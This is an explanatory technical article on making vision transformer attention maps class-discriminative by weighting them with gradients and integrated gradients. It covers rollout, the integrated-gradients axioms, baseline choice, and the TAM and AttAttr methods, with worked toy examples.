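# Integrated gradients as weights on attention maps: class discrimination, noise and the Riemann sum

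## Attention maps and why they need a weight

A vision transformer is a neural network that classifies an image by cutting it into patches and mixing information between them through an operation called attention. Attention gives every pair of patches a weight between 0 and 1, and researchers often draw some of these weights over the image as a heat map, called an attention map, to show which parts of the image the network used. Some explanation methods multiply this map by the gradient of the score for one class, averaged along a path from a blank starting point to the real input.

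Multiplying an attention map by the gradient of a class score makes the result depend on the class, since the map alone is the same for every class. Averaging the gradient is a further step meant to reduce noise, and the need for it is much less obvious. Following one image through the network to the point where the class first comes in shows why the map is the same for every class.

### From pixels to a class score

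*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer (ViT) in several sizes. Much of the work on explaining ViTs uses ViT-B/16, the "Base" size with patches of 16 × 16 pixels. An image of 224 × 224 pixels gives a 14 × 14 grid of 196 patches. A learned linear map turns each patch into a vector of 768 numbers, and the network adds a learned vector that encodes the patch's position. The network also puts a class token, written [CLS], at the front of the sequence. This extra vector corresponds to no part of the image and brings the total to 197 vectors, or tokens.

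The tokens pass through 12 blocks. Each block contains an attention step with 12 "heads" working in parallel, followed by a small feed-forward network that treats every token separately. Inside a head, three learned linear maps turn each token into a query, a key and a value, each a vector of length $d = 64$. With the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the head computes

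$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \text{output} = AV.$$

The entry $A_{ij}$ is large when the query of token $i$ matches the key of token $j$. The softmax normalizes each row of $A$, so the entries in a row are non-negative and sum to one. The head's output for token $i$ is the average of the value vectors, weighted by row $i$. $A$ is a $197 \times 197$ matrix, and with 12 heads in each of 12 blocks, one image produces 144 such matrices.

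The attention weight sets how much of a value vector goes into the average but does not indicate what that vector contains. The block also has residual connections, which add the output of the attention step to the incoming tokens, and then add the output of the feed-forward network to that sum. A token therefore carries its old content forward even when all its attention goes to other tokens.

After the last block, the classifier takes only the final state of the class token as input. In a fine-tuned model, the classifier is a single linear layer with one output per class, so it has 1,000 outputs for the ImageNet photo collection. These outputs are the logits, and a final softmax turns them into probabilities. The class score $F_c$ is the logit or probability for one chosen class $c$. The choice of $c$ first matters here, after the network has computed all 144 attention matrices.

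### Raw attention and rollout

The simplest attention map, usually called raw attention, uses only the last block. One averages the 12 heads, takes the class token's row, drops the token's own entry, and arranges the remaining 196 weights as a 14 × 14 picture.

A token in the last block no longer represents a single patch, because the eleven earlier blocks have mixed in information from the others. In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) studied how this mixing affects attention in a small six-layer text transformer that they trained to predict whether the next verb in a sentence is singular or plural. Above the third layer, the raw attention weights were almost uniform. They also blanked out each word in turn and measured how much the prediction changed. Over 2,000 test sentences, raw attention at the final layer had a rank correlation of only 0.29 with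 these changes.

Their remedy, rollout, traces attention back through all the layers. Write $\bar A^{(l)}$ for the attention matrix of block $l$ averaged over heads. The residual connection adds a token to its own attention output, so in matrix form the block multiplies the tokens by $\bar A^{(l)} + I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Halving this sum makes the rows add up to one again, and multiplying across the 12 blocks gives

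$$R = \hat A^{(12)} \hat A^{(11)} \cdots \hat A^{(1)}, \qquad \hat A^{(l)} = \tfrac12 \bar A^{(l)} + \tfrac12 I.$$

The attention map is again the class token's row, now of $R$. With only two blocks, the product expands to

$$R = \tfrac14\left(\bar A^{(2)}\bar A^{(1)} + \bar A^{(2)} + \bar A^{(1)} + I\right),$$

which has one term for information that moved between tokens in both blocks, one for each block in which it moved alone, and one for information that stayed put. Twelve blocks give 4,096 such terms. Erel, Dünkel and colleagues (2025), in *Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains*, describe the same product as a random walk: since every row sums to one, each matrix holds the probabilities of stepping from one token to another.

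In the verb experiment, rollout reached a correlation of 0.71 at the final layer, compared with 0.29 for raw attention. The gain nearly vanished on a second text model, a compact version of the language model BERT fine-tuned to classify sentiment, where the correlations with input gradients were 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout. Abnar and Zuidema urge caution because rollout makes simplifying assumptions. One of these is the formula's equal weighting of the residual and attention paths, each set to one half by convention. Wu, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Token Transformation Matters*, object that the two paths need not contribute equally, and that a patch with a high attention weight may add little if its transformed vector is short or points in an unhelpful direction.

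### How researchers score a map

To compare maps on images, Yuan, Li and colleagues, in *Explaining Information Flow Inside Vision Transformers Using Markov Chain*, a 2021 workshop paper, used a set of measures that recur throughout this literature:

- Deletion removes pixels in order of importance, most important first, and takes the area under the curve of the predicted class's probability; a good map makes the probability collapse early.
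- Insertion starts without the pixels and adds them back in the same order, so a good map makes the probability rise early.
- Positive perturbation also masks the most important pixels first, but tracks the model's accuracy over many images while the masked share grows from 0 to 90%.
- Negative perturbation masks the least important pixels first, and a good map leaves the accuracy high for as long as possible.
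- Segmentation overlap, or mIoU (mean intersection over union), cuts the map at a threshold and compares the result with a reference outline of the object: the area the two share, divided by the area that either covers, then averaged.

On ViT-B/16, Yuan and colleagues report the following scores for the two maps described so far.

| Measure | Better | Raw attention | Rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | lower | 21.83 | 16.57 |
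| Insertion | higher | 50.82 | 59.47 |
| Positive perturbation | lower | 28.04 | 24.10 |
| Negative perturbation | higher | 49.72 | 57.79 |
| mIoU | higher | 38.16 | 57.17 |

Rollout scores best in every row, but the result depends on the model. On DeiT-B, a vision transformer of the same size with a different training recipe, the same paper reports that rollout does worse than raw attention on deletion (26.39 against 21.05) and on mIoU (29.48 against 34.78).

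### The missing class

Both formulas contain attention matrices, and rollout adds identity matrices, but neither contains the target class $c$. For a photograph of an elephant and a zebra, raw attention therefore gives the same map as the explanation for both classes. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) points out that rollout's result for a given image does not change with the target class either. The paper adds that rollout cannot distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it. Attention weights are never negative, so their products cannot be either.

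A method can score well on the five measures without being class-discriminative, that is, without its map changing appropriately when one asks about another class. Deletion and insertion measure the probability of the predicted class, the perturbation tests measure accuracy, and the overlap test compares one map with one outline. In the ViT-B/16 comparison, rollout, which is not class-specific, even has a higher mIoU than the class-specific method of Chefer and colleagues, 57.17 against 55.70. Yuan and colleagues make the case for class discrimination with pictures instead, including one of an elephant and a zebra.

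Researchers also disagree on the older, broader question of whether attention weights explain anything at all. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied text models built on recurrent networks and found that attention agreed only weakly with gradient-based importance, with average rank correlations between 0.08 and 0.47 depending on the dataset. They could also swap in very different attention weights and get nearly the same prediction. In one negative film review, moving the attention from "waste" to "was" left the output at 0.01. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation result but objected to the swaps, because the alternative weights came from a separate search on each example, detached from the parameters that compute attention. They also argued that attention offers "an explanation; not the explanation". They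 were able to train whole models to produce alternative weights, but a simpler classifier mostly performed worse with those weights than with the originals. On IMDb film reviews, its F1 score was 0.905 with the original weights and 0.700 with the alternatives, though there was no gap on anemia diagnoses, one of the four datasets. The question is still open. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) finds no definitive theoretical support for either side, while Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, argue that the formal arguments against attention are incorrect. It is also unclear how far any of this applies to a ViT, since the debate mostly concerns text classifiers with a single attention mechanism, as *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) notes.

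The elephant and zebra example doesn't depend on settling that dispute. Many of the disputed text models choose between two labels, so evidence for one is evidence against the other and a single attention map may be enough. With 1,000 classes, a single map is not enough, even if all of Wiegreffe and Pinter's arguments are correct.

### The gradient as a weight

The map needs a factor that depends on $c$, and the obvious candidate is the derivative of the class score with respect to the attention matrix, $\partial F_c / \partial A$. Each entry is the rate at which the score for class $c$ changes with the corresponding attention weight.

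A toy network with invented numbers shows the effect. Take an image of two patches, the first showing an elephant and the second a zebra, and a single attention head. The class token gives the patches weights of 0.6 and 0.4. Their value vectors are (3, −1) and (−1, 4), and the classifier reads the elephant score from the first coordinate of the head's output and the zebra score from the second. The output is

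$$0.6\,(3, -1) + 0.4\,(-1, 4) = (1.4,\ 1.0).$$

The attention map is (0.6, 0.4) for both questions. The derivatives of the elephant score with respect to the two weights are 3 and −1, and those of the zebra score are −1 and 4. Multiplying attention by derivative gives (1.8, −0.4) for "elephant" and (−0.6, 1.6) for "zebra". Each animal has its own map, in which positive entries mark support for that animal and negative entries mark opposition. The maps differ because the derivatives depend on the content of the value vectors, which raw attention leaves out.

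Abnar and Zuidema had already suggested adjusting attention weights with gradient-based methods as future work. The usual form today, in the notation of Wu and colleagues, is

$$C = I + \mathbb{E}_h\left[\left(\frac{\partial F_c}{\partial A}\right)^{+} \odot A\right],$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, $\mathbb{E}_h$ averages over heads, and the plus sign sets negative derivatives to zero, so that only support for the class survives. In the toy example the −0.4 and the −0.6 would disappear. Chefer and colleagues use a close relative in which a relevance score, propagated back from the output, takes the place of $A$. In both cases multiplying the matrices across blocks, as in rollout, carries the result back to the patches.

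*Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers* (Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke, 2025) gives a reason for multiplying each attention weight by its derivative. If the class score were a linear function of the attention matrix, the sum of these products over all entries would recover the part of the score that comes from attention. The toy network is linear, and its products add up to the elephant score: 1.8 − 0.4 = 1.4. A real vision transformer is not linear, because a feed-forward network, normalisation steps and, if one works with probabilities, another softmax lie between the last attention matrix and the class score. The derivative then depends on where one takes it, and a derivative taken only at the actual image describes only very small changes around that image.

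Yuan and colleagues' method, Transition Attention Maps, weights attention by the average of derivatives taken at a series of points between a black image and the real one, an idea borrowed from a technique called integrated gradients. They say they use integration because it keeps the relevant parts of the gradient and reduces its noise. Integration is not needed to make the map depend on the class, since a single gradient was enough to tell the elephant from the zebra in the toy example.

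## How integrated gradients differ from a plain gradient

A plain gradient measures how the class score changes when a pixel in the actual image becomes slightly brighter or darker. Integrated gradients (IG) use a baseline, a reference image that represents the absence of signal and is usually black. They divide the total change in class score from the baseline to the image among the pixels.

The distinction would hardly matter for a linear score, as with the toy network earlier. The two measures differ when the score is nonlinear, and most when it rises and then levels off.

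### A score that has stopped rising

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, the paper that introduced IG, illustrate the problem with a network that has one input and one ReLU, a unit that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero:

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x).$$

The function $f(x) = \min(x, 1)$ equals $x$ up to $x = 1$ and stays at 1 after that. Between a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, and the only feature must account for the entire rise. The gradient at the input is nevertheless 0. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the path from 0 to 2, where the slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the average is 1/2. It then multiplies this average by the distance between baseline and input, which gives 2 × 1/2 = 1, the full rise in $f$.

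The zero gradient is correct, since small changes around $x = 2$ have no effect, but it doesn't explain why the output is 1 rather than 0. This is an example of saturation, in which a feature has already raised the score and small changes to it no longer matter.

*Attributing a deep network’s prediction to its input features*, a post on the Unofficial Google Data Science Blog based on the 2017 paper, describes saturation in an image classifier. The network gave a photograph of a fireboat a probability of 0.999961 for the class "fireboat". Multiplying each pixel by its gradient and adding up the products gave only $4.6 \times 10^{-5}$, and the resulting picture highlighted pixels below a bridge. The researchers then made a series of dimmer copies of the photograph, down to black. As brightness increased from black, the probability rose steeply, then flattened out above about 20% brightness.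 The gradients were larger in the dim images and highlighted the boat and its spout of water.

Some of this flatness comes from the final softmax. The derivative of a probability $p$ with respect to its own logit is $p(1-p)$, which is about $3.9 \times 10^{-5}$ for the fireboat. Using the logit as the class score removes this factor, but units earlier in the network can also saturate.

### The definition, and why the attributions add up

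Write $F$ for the score of the chosen class, $x$ for the input and $x'$ for the baseline. The attribution that IG gives to feature $i$, for instance one pixel, is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the point $x' + \alpha(x - x')$ moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. With a black baseline, the whole image brightens evenly. The integral is the average gradient along this line, and the factor in front of it is the distance the feature travels. In practice, a finite sum approximates the integral.

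The attributions add up to the total change in the score, a property called completeness. To see why, follow the score along the path by defining

$$g(\alpha) = F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big),$$

so that $g(0)$ is the score at the baseline and $g(1)$ the score at the input. All the features move at once, and the chain rule adds up their effects:

$$g'(\alpha) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}.$$

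By the fundamental theorem of calculus, integrating this derivative from 0 to 1 recovers the total change in $g$. Taking the integral of each term separately then gives

$$F(x) - F(x') = \int_0^1 g'(\alpha)\, d\alpha = \sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x).$$

If the baseline has a score near zero, the attributions add up to the score of the image. The averaged gradient on its own does not add up this way. In the ReLU example it is 1/2, while the output rises by 1.

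The proof of completeness has to allow for ReLUs, which have no derivative at their corner. Lerma and Lucas (2021) point out in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* that completeness can fail under the conditions Sundararajan and colleagues assumed were enough, namely that $F$ is continuous everywhere and differentiable almost everywhere. Cantor's staircase meets both conditions and climbs from 0 to 1, but its derivative is zero almost everywhere, so the derivative integrates to 0 instead of 1. A more practical problem is the function $\max(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), because the straight path runs along the line $x_1 = x_2$, where the partial derivatives do not exist. Lerma and Lucas prove completeness under two conditions: the output changes at no more than some fixed rate as the input changes, and $F$ is differentiable at almost every point of the path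 itself. They consider the result suitable for common deep networks.

With a zero baseline, IG equals input times gradient for any network in which multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number, according to the technical review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024). The gradient in such a network is constant along the path, so the average gradient equals the gradient at the input. The softmax and normalisation steps of a vision transformer break this proportionality.

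### The axioms

Many other ways of dividing up the score also satisfy completeness, so completeness alone does not single out IG. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore listed properties that any attribution method ought to have. They chose this approach because every empirical test they could think of failed to separate three sources of error: unnatural images created by altering pixels, faults in the model, and faults in the attribution method. The deletion and insertion scores described earlier have the same problem.

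| Property | Requirement | Plain gradient | IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | If input and baseline differ in one feature and have different scores, that feature gets a non-zero attribution | no | yes |
| Dummy | A feature on which the score never depends gets zero | yes | yes |
| Implementation invariance | Two networks with the same output for every input get the same attributions | yes | yes |
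| Linearity | The attributions for $aF + bG$ are $a$ times those for $F$ plus $b$ times those for $G$ | yes | yes |
| Symmetry | If swapping two features never changes the score, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal attributions | yes | yes |
| Completeness | The attributions sum to $F(x) - F(x')$ | no | yes |

The plain gradient violates only sensitivity and completeness, the two properties that involve the difference in score between baseline and input. It violates both in the ReLU example.

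DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation avoid saturation by passing finite differences, instead of derivatives, backwards through the layers. Finite differences do not in general obey the chain rule, so the result can depend on how the network computes its output. These methods could then give different explanations for two networks that agree on every possible image, which violates implementation invariance.

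### Is the straight path special?

Integrated gradients follows a straight line from the baseline to the input, but other paths are possible. Take $F = x_1x_2$ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). Along the straight path, each feature receives 1/2. If we raise $x_1$ first and then $x_2$, the product stays at 0 during the first move and rises to 1 during the second, so $x_1$ receives 0 and $x_2$ receives 1. Both results satisfy completeness because the attributions sum to 1, the total change in $F$. Sundararajan and colleagues call methods that integrate gradients along a path from the baseline to the input "path methods".

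"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" claims that path methods are the only ones that satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness. This claim relies on a theorem that Friedman proved in 2004 about sharing the cost of a project among its participants. The paper also claims that IG, which uses a straight-line path, is the only path method that preserves symmetry.

Even in the original paper, IG is unique only among methods that use a single path. The Shapley value, which also comes from the theory of cost sharing, satisfies the same axioms but averages each feature's effect over every order in which the features can be switched from their baseline values to their input values. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), IG gives the whole change to $x_1$ because it is the smaller value all along the straight path, while the Shapley value gives each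 feature 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective". Their practical objection to the Shapley value is the amount of computation it needs, since an image of 100 × 100 pixels has 10,000 features and therefore 10,000! orderings.

Later work found gaps in both claims. Lerma and Lucas address the second by pointing out that the symmetry axiom constrains the path only when two features have the same value in the baseline and the same value in the input. They therefore wrote down a rule that uses a straight path in those cases and a curved one in all others. They admit that the rule is artificial and see no reason to give up the straight line, which is still the simplest choice. But researchers also use curved paths for practical reasons. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) adapts the path to reduce noise and includes a proof that its method also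 preserves symmetry.

*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) shows that the first claim is false as stated. In Friedman's setting, extra demand never lowers the total cost and nobody pays a negative share. But a class score can fall as a pixel gets brighter, so attributions must be allowed to be negative, and this permits paths that double back. With $F = x_1x_2$ again, suppose the path goes once around the unit square, from (0, 0) through (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1) back to (0, 0), and then through (1, 0) to (1, 1). The attributions are −1 for $x_1$ and 2 for $x_2$. They add up to 1, the change in $F$, but $x_1$ gets a negative attribution even though raising it never lowers the product.

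To rule out such cases, Lundstrom and colleagues add an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, under which no feature may get a negative attribution if the score never falls as features move from their baseline towards their input values. The only methods that satisfy this axiom as well as completeness, linearity and dummy are averages over paths on which no feature reverses direction. These methods still include both IG and the Shapley value.

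Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, restore uniqueness with further axioms. One of these, affine scale invariance, requires attributions to stay the same when a feature changes units, say from Fahrenheit to Celsius. This closes the gap that Lerma and Lucas found. If every feature differs between the baseline and the input, changing units can turn the baseline into all zeros and the input into all ones. Symmetry then requires all features to rise together along a straight line, which remains straight when the units are changed back.

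IG can also be characterized by how it divides a product of powers among the features. For $x_1^{100}x_2$ with baseline (0, 0) and input (2, 2), the output is $2^{101}$. The Shapley value splits this equally between the two features, whereas IG divides it in proportion to their exponents and gives 100/101 to $x_1$. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show that this rule and a continuity condition completely determine IG for functions with convergent Taylor series.

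These repairs make the mathematics sound, but the argument for IG is now only as strong as the added axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn say that a single best attribution method is unlikely to exist, and that the extra axioms indicate the contexts in which IG is preferable. Someone working with pixels has no units to convert, so affine scale invariance is more a reasonable convention than a requirement. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) adds that the existing axioms tend to produce similar attributions. If so, agreement between two methods that satisfy them is weak evidence that either is right.

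### What a complete attribution leaves open

A more basic objection is that IG attributions do not, in general, show what would happen if a feature changed, though people often read them that way. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for complete and linear methods, which include IG and SHAP (a popular family of methods based on the Shapley value). With these methods, a large positive value does not always mean that increasing the feature raises the score, and a value of zero does not always mean that the feature does not matter.

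Three functions of one variable show the problem. Each is 0 at the baseline $x = 0$ and 1 at the input $x = 2$. The first, $x/2$, is still rising at the input. The second, the saturated ReLU example, is flat there. The third rises with slope 1 until $x = 1.5$ and then falls with slope −1. By completeness, the attribution is 1 in all three cases, although the slopes at the input are 1/2, 0 and −1. Leaving out the multiplication by the difference between input and baseline doesn't distinguish the functions either, since the averaged gradient is 1/2 each time.

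The theorem extends this to many features. If the class of possible models is rich enough and the baseline lies outside a given neighbourhood of the input, then for any model behaviour in that neighbourhood and any attribution value for a feature, some model in the class has both. Neural networks of reasonable size are rich enough. When a user relies on the attribution alone to distinguish two kinds of local behaviour, such as the score rising or falling with the feature, the user's rates of correct answers for the two kinds add up to at most 1 in the worst case over models, which is no better than tossing a coin.

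This is a worst-case result, so real networks might still behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular datasets and three datasets of small images, with ten trained networks for each. One task was to tell whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and the other was to tell whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. IG and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. On tabular data, the plain gradient and other local methods sometimes did much better. On images, every method was near chance. The image models were convolutional networks and each feature was a single pixel, so the experiments provide little direct evidence about maps over the patches of a vision transformer.

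Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient always detects whether the output is sensitive to a feature if the changes are small enough, whereas a complete and linear method may fail even then. For larger changes, they recommend querying the model repeatedly instead of using attributions. With ten features, such as the pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, about 20,000 evaluations detect over 90% of the cases in which a 5% change in the features moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms. This assumes that the model's output changes no faster than its input.

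All of this is consistent with completeness. In the three-function example, the attribution of 1 correctly accounts for the change from baseline to input, and Sundararajan and colleagues define attribution relative to a baseline. However, the theorem does rule out a common use of attributions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patient survival, but such values do not guarantee that conclusion. The theorem does not cover special cases such as linear models, where IG recovers the behaviour exactly.

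For an image, the deletion test falls between measuring the effect of a small change, as a plain gradient does, and measuring the change from the baseline to the full image, as IG does. Removing a pixel is a large change, but the other pixels stay at full brightness, whereas the IG path dims all of them together. A good IG map may therefore do well on deletion, but completeness doesn't guarantee it.

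### Which baseline?

All of these attributions depend on the choice of baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues ask for a baseline that has a score near zero and contains no signal. A low score is not enough, because someone could imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope so that its score for "elephant" is zero. Attributions computed with that photograph as the baseline would partly reflect the photograph. For object recognition, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black image. They say that an image of random noise would also qualify, but that black may show edges more cleanly.

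With a black baseline image, any black pixel in the input gets zero attribution, whatever the network does with it, because $x_i - x'_i = 0$. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the example of a black camera, whose dark pixels very likely help the model to recognise it. This flaw is more serious in medicine. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) rejects the black baseline for skin cancer images because black is strongly associated with melanoma, so the method would give almost no importance to the lesion itself.

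The multiplication causes the forced zero, so the averaged gradient does not have it. But its path still begins at a black image, which is usually a statistical outlier for a trained model, according to *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020). The gradients near that end of the path describe the network's behaviour on inputs unlike its training data.

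Changing the baseline's colour doesn't solve the problem, because any uniform baseline gives zero attribution to pixels of its own colour. Researchers have proposed many other single baselines, including a blurred copy of the image, random pixels, and the image that differs most from the input. *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* (2022) proposes another, on the grounds that a baseline should be uninformative. *Global Counterfactual Directions* (2024) describes an approach from medical imaging in which a generative network edits the input into a realistic image for which the classifier's output is near zero. The path then runs through the generator's internal representation, so the intermediate images should look plausible too.

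Another remedy is to average over several baselines. With one black and one white baseline, a black pixel gets zero from the first but −1 times its averaged gradient from the second (on a brightness scale from 0 to 1), so it can appear on the combined map. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) presents Expected Gradients, which draws its baselines from a dataset of real images and so does not force any particular pixel value to be unimportant. Lundstrom and colleagues show that a form of completeness still holds after averaging, with the attributions summing to the input's score minus the baselines' average score.

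A plain average of IG maps gives poor baselines as much influence as good ones. *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) weights the baselines separately for each image. The method computes an IG map for every baseline, masks pixels in the order of that map, and counts how many are masked before the class score falls to a set fraction of its original value. Baselines with smaller counts get larger weights. The standard set has six baselines: black, white, the image's median colour, the average colour of its corners and two images of random noise.

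They compared this weighting with Expected Gradients on seven networks. On ViT-B/16, the deletion score improved from 0.132 to 0.106, and the overlap score, where higher is better, from 0.387 to 0.409. Both relative gains were the smallest among the seven networks, and the overlap gain was barely significant (p = 0.046). The deletion score somewhat favors this method because the weights come from a masking test that closely resembles deletion, so overlap is the more independent check. The method also requires additional model evaluations for every baseline.

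Bilodeau and colleagues also found that their results depended on the baseline, and that an all-zero baseline generally did worse than one made of each feature's minimum value. They argue that nobody can know in advance which baseline is right for a task without strong additional knowledge of the data and the model.

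## Three ways to put the integral into an attention explanation

Integrated gradients uses the pixels in three ways: it moves them along a path, averages the gradient with respect to them along that path, and multiplies the average by the distance they moved. An attention explanation needs scores for something inside the network, such as attention weights or tokens, and its designers can choose the quantity for each step separately.

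Transition Attention Maps (TAM), Self-Attention Attribution (AttAttr) and the integrated version of Class-Discriminative Attention Maps (CDAM) make different choices.

| Method | What moves along the path | Derivative with respect to | What multiplies the average | Complete? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAM | the image | the last block's attention weights | attention traced down to a lower block | no |
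| AttAttr | one layer's attention matrices | the same matrices | the same matrices | yes, over all heads of the layer |
| Integrated CDAM | the tokens entering the last block | the same tokens | the same tokens | yes, over all these tokens |

All three paths start at zero, so in AttAttr and Integrated CDAM each quantity's final value equals its total change along the path. In TAM, the derivative is taken with respect to a different quantity from the one that changes along the path.

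### TAM scales the image

TAM multiplies two lists of numbers, each with one entry per token. The first comes from tracing attention back from the class token towards the patches. Only the second, an averaged gradient, depends on the class.

Yuan and colleagues call the first list the states. It starts as the class token's row in the last block's attention matrix, averaged over heads. The algorithm then works down through the blocks and updates the list in each one. For ViT-B/16, with its 12 blocks, it computes

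$$s \leftarrow \bar A^{(12)}_{\text{[CLS]}}, \qquad \text{then} \qquad s \leftarrow \tfrac12 s + \tfrac12 s\bar A^{(l)} \quad \text{for } l = 11, 10, \ldots, l_{\text{end}}+1.$$

The paper describes this as a Markov chain, a random walk like the earlier one for rollout. The walk starts at the class token, and each entry of $s$ is the probability that the walk is currently at the corresponding token, so the entries always add up to one.

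This is nearly the class token's row in rollout, with the same conventional half-and-half split. Unlike rollout, TAM has no residual term for the last block and can stop early. With $l_{\text{end}} = 4$, which worked best in most of Yuan and colleagues' tests, the calculation ends with block 5's matrix, so the walk takes seven steps instead of eleven. They stop early on the grounds that the first blocks extract local features, which contribute little to locating the object.

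The second list is

$$W_c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial F_c\big(\tfrac{k}{m}X\big)}{\partial A^{(12)}}\right), \qquad m = 20.$$

The network processes 20 copies of the image $X$, with pixel values scaled by 1/20, 2/20, and so on up to 1. For each copy, backpropagation gives the derivative of the class score with respect to the attention weights that the last block computed for that copy. TAM averages the 20 derivatives and sets negative averages to zero. The explanation is the product $W_c \odot s$, without the class token's own entry, arranged as a 14 × 14 picture.

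As written, the two factors have different sizes, because the derivative has an entry for every pair of tokens in every head. The code in InterpretDL, the open-source library where Yuan and colleagues released TAM, applies the ReLU to each head, averages over heads and keeps only the class token's row. Dropping the other rows loses nothing, because the classifier uses only the class token and so the derivatives for the other rows of the last block are zero. The code also omits the two factors of one half in the update. This doubles $s$ at every step, so after seven steps each entry is 128 times as large, but the picture looks the same.

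Multiplying the two lists position by position is a problem because their entries refer to different depths in the network. Entry $i$ of $W_c$ describes the effect of the class token attending more to token $i$ in block 12. Entry $i$ of $s$, with early stopping at 4, describes how much attention leads back to position $i$ at the entrance to block 5. In the seven blocks between, token $i$ has taken in information from other patches, which is why attention is traced back.

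An example with invented numbers shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the class token gives two tokens attention of 0.5 each in the last block, and the averaged gradients are 2 for the first token and 0 for the second. In the block below, both tokens attended entirely to the second patch. The update then gives $s = (0.25, 0.75)$, and TAM's map is $(0.5, 0)$. But by the half-and-half rule, half of the first token's content came from the second patch, which the map scores at 0. Weighting the attention by the gradient first gives $(1, 0)$, and tracing that back through the lower block gives $(0.5, 0.5)$.

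The formula from Wu and colleagues quoted earlier multiplies attention by gradient within each block before combining the blocks, so it avoids this mismatch, but it needs gradients from every block. The mismatch matters more the further tokens drift from their own patches, and residual connections limit that drift. In Yuan and colleagues' ablation, the map without the transitions did worse on six of seven measures, so the traced states are useful despite the mismatch.

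The other weak point is the baseline. Yuan and colleagues set it to zero and call this a black image, which is correct only if the scaling comes before pixel normalisation. Normalisation usually subtracts an average colour and divides by a standard deviation, so zero then represents the average colour, typically a shade of grey, and black is negative. With a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25, for example, black becomes −2.

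InterpretDL multiplies the image array by $\alpha$ after preprocessing and passes the result directly to the network. If the network takes normalised pixels as input, the path therefore starts at a uniform grey image, and the picture gains contrast along the way instead of brightness. Getting the black baseline described in the paper requires scaling the pixels before normalising them.

This matters less for TAM than it would for IG on pixels. TAM doesn't multiply gradients by the difference between a pixel's value and its baseline value, so a pixel that matches the baseline's colour isn't automatically scored zero. The baseline only determines the images at which TAM takes its gradients.

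### AttAttr scales the attention

Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Attention Attribution*, scale the attention weights and keep the input fixed. They worked with the language model BERT, whose tokens are words or pieces of words, but the formula applies equally to image patches.

Take one layer and write $A = [A_1, \ldots, A_{12}]$ for the attention matrices of its heads. With the tokens that enter this layer held fixed, the class score is a function $F(A)$ of these matrices. The attribution for head $h$ is

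$$\mathrm{Attr}_h(A) = A_h \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\alpha A)}{\partial A_h}\, d\alpha.$$

At $\alpha = 0$, no token in this layer attends to anything. As $\alpha$ grows, the weights in all heads grow in proportion until they reach their actual values, while the layers above run as usual. Since the baseline is a set of zero matrices, the difference between the actual weights and the baseline is $A_h$ itself, and the formula is IG with attention weights in place of pixels. Hao and colleagues approximate the integral with 20 steps.

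A single weight is enough to show what the integral adds. Suppose the class token gives attention $a = 0.6$ to a patch, the patch's value vector adds 2 units to the score per unit of attention, and the score cannot rise above 1:

$$F(a) = \min(2a, 1).$$

At $a = 0.6$, the patch would contribute 1.2 units without the cap, so the score is 1 and its gradient is 0. Attention times plain gradient therefore assigns the patch 0, although the score would be 0 without the patch. Along the path from 0 to 0.6, the slope is 2 until the attention reaches 0.5, at $\alpha = 5/6$, and 0 after that. The average slope is $2 \times 5/6 \approx 1.667$. Multiplying it by 0.6 gives 1, the whole score.

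With many weights, completeness holds for the same reason as it did for pixels:

$$F(A) - F(0) = \sum_h \sum_{i,j} \big[\mathrm{Attr}_h(A)\big]_{ij}.$$

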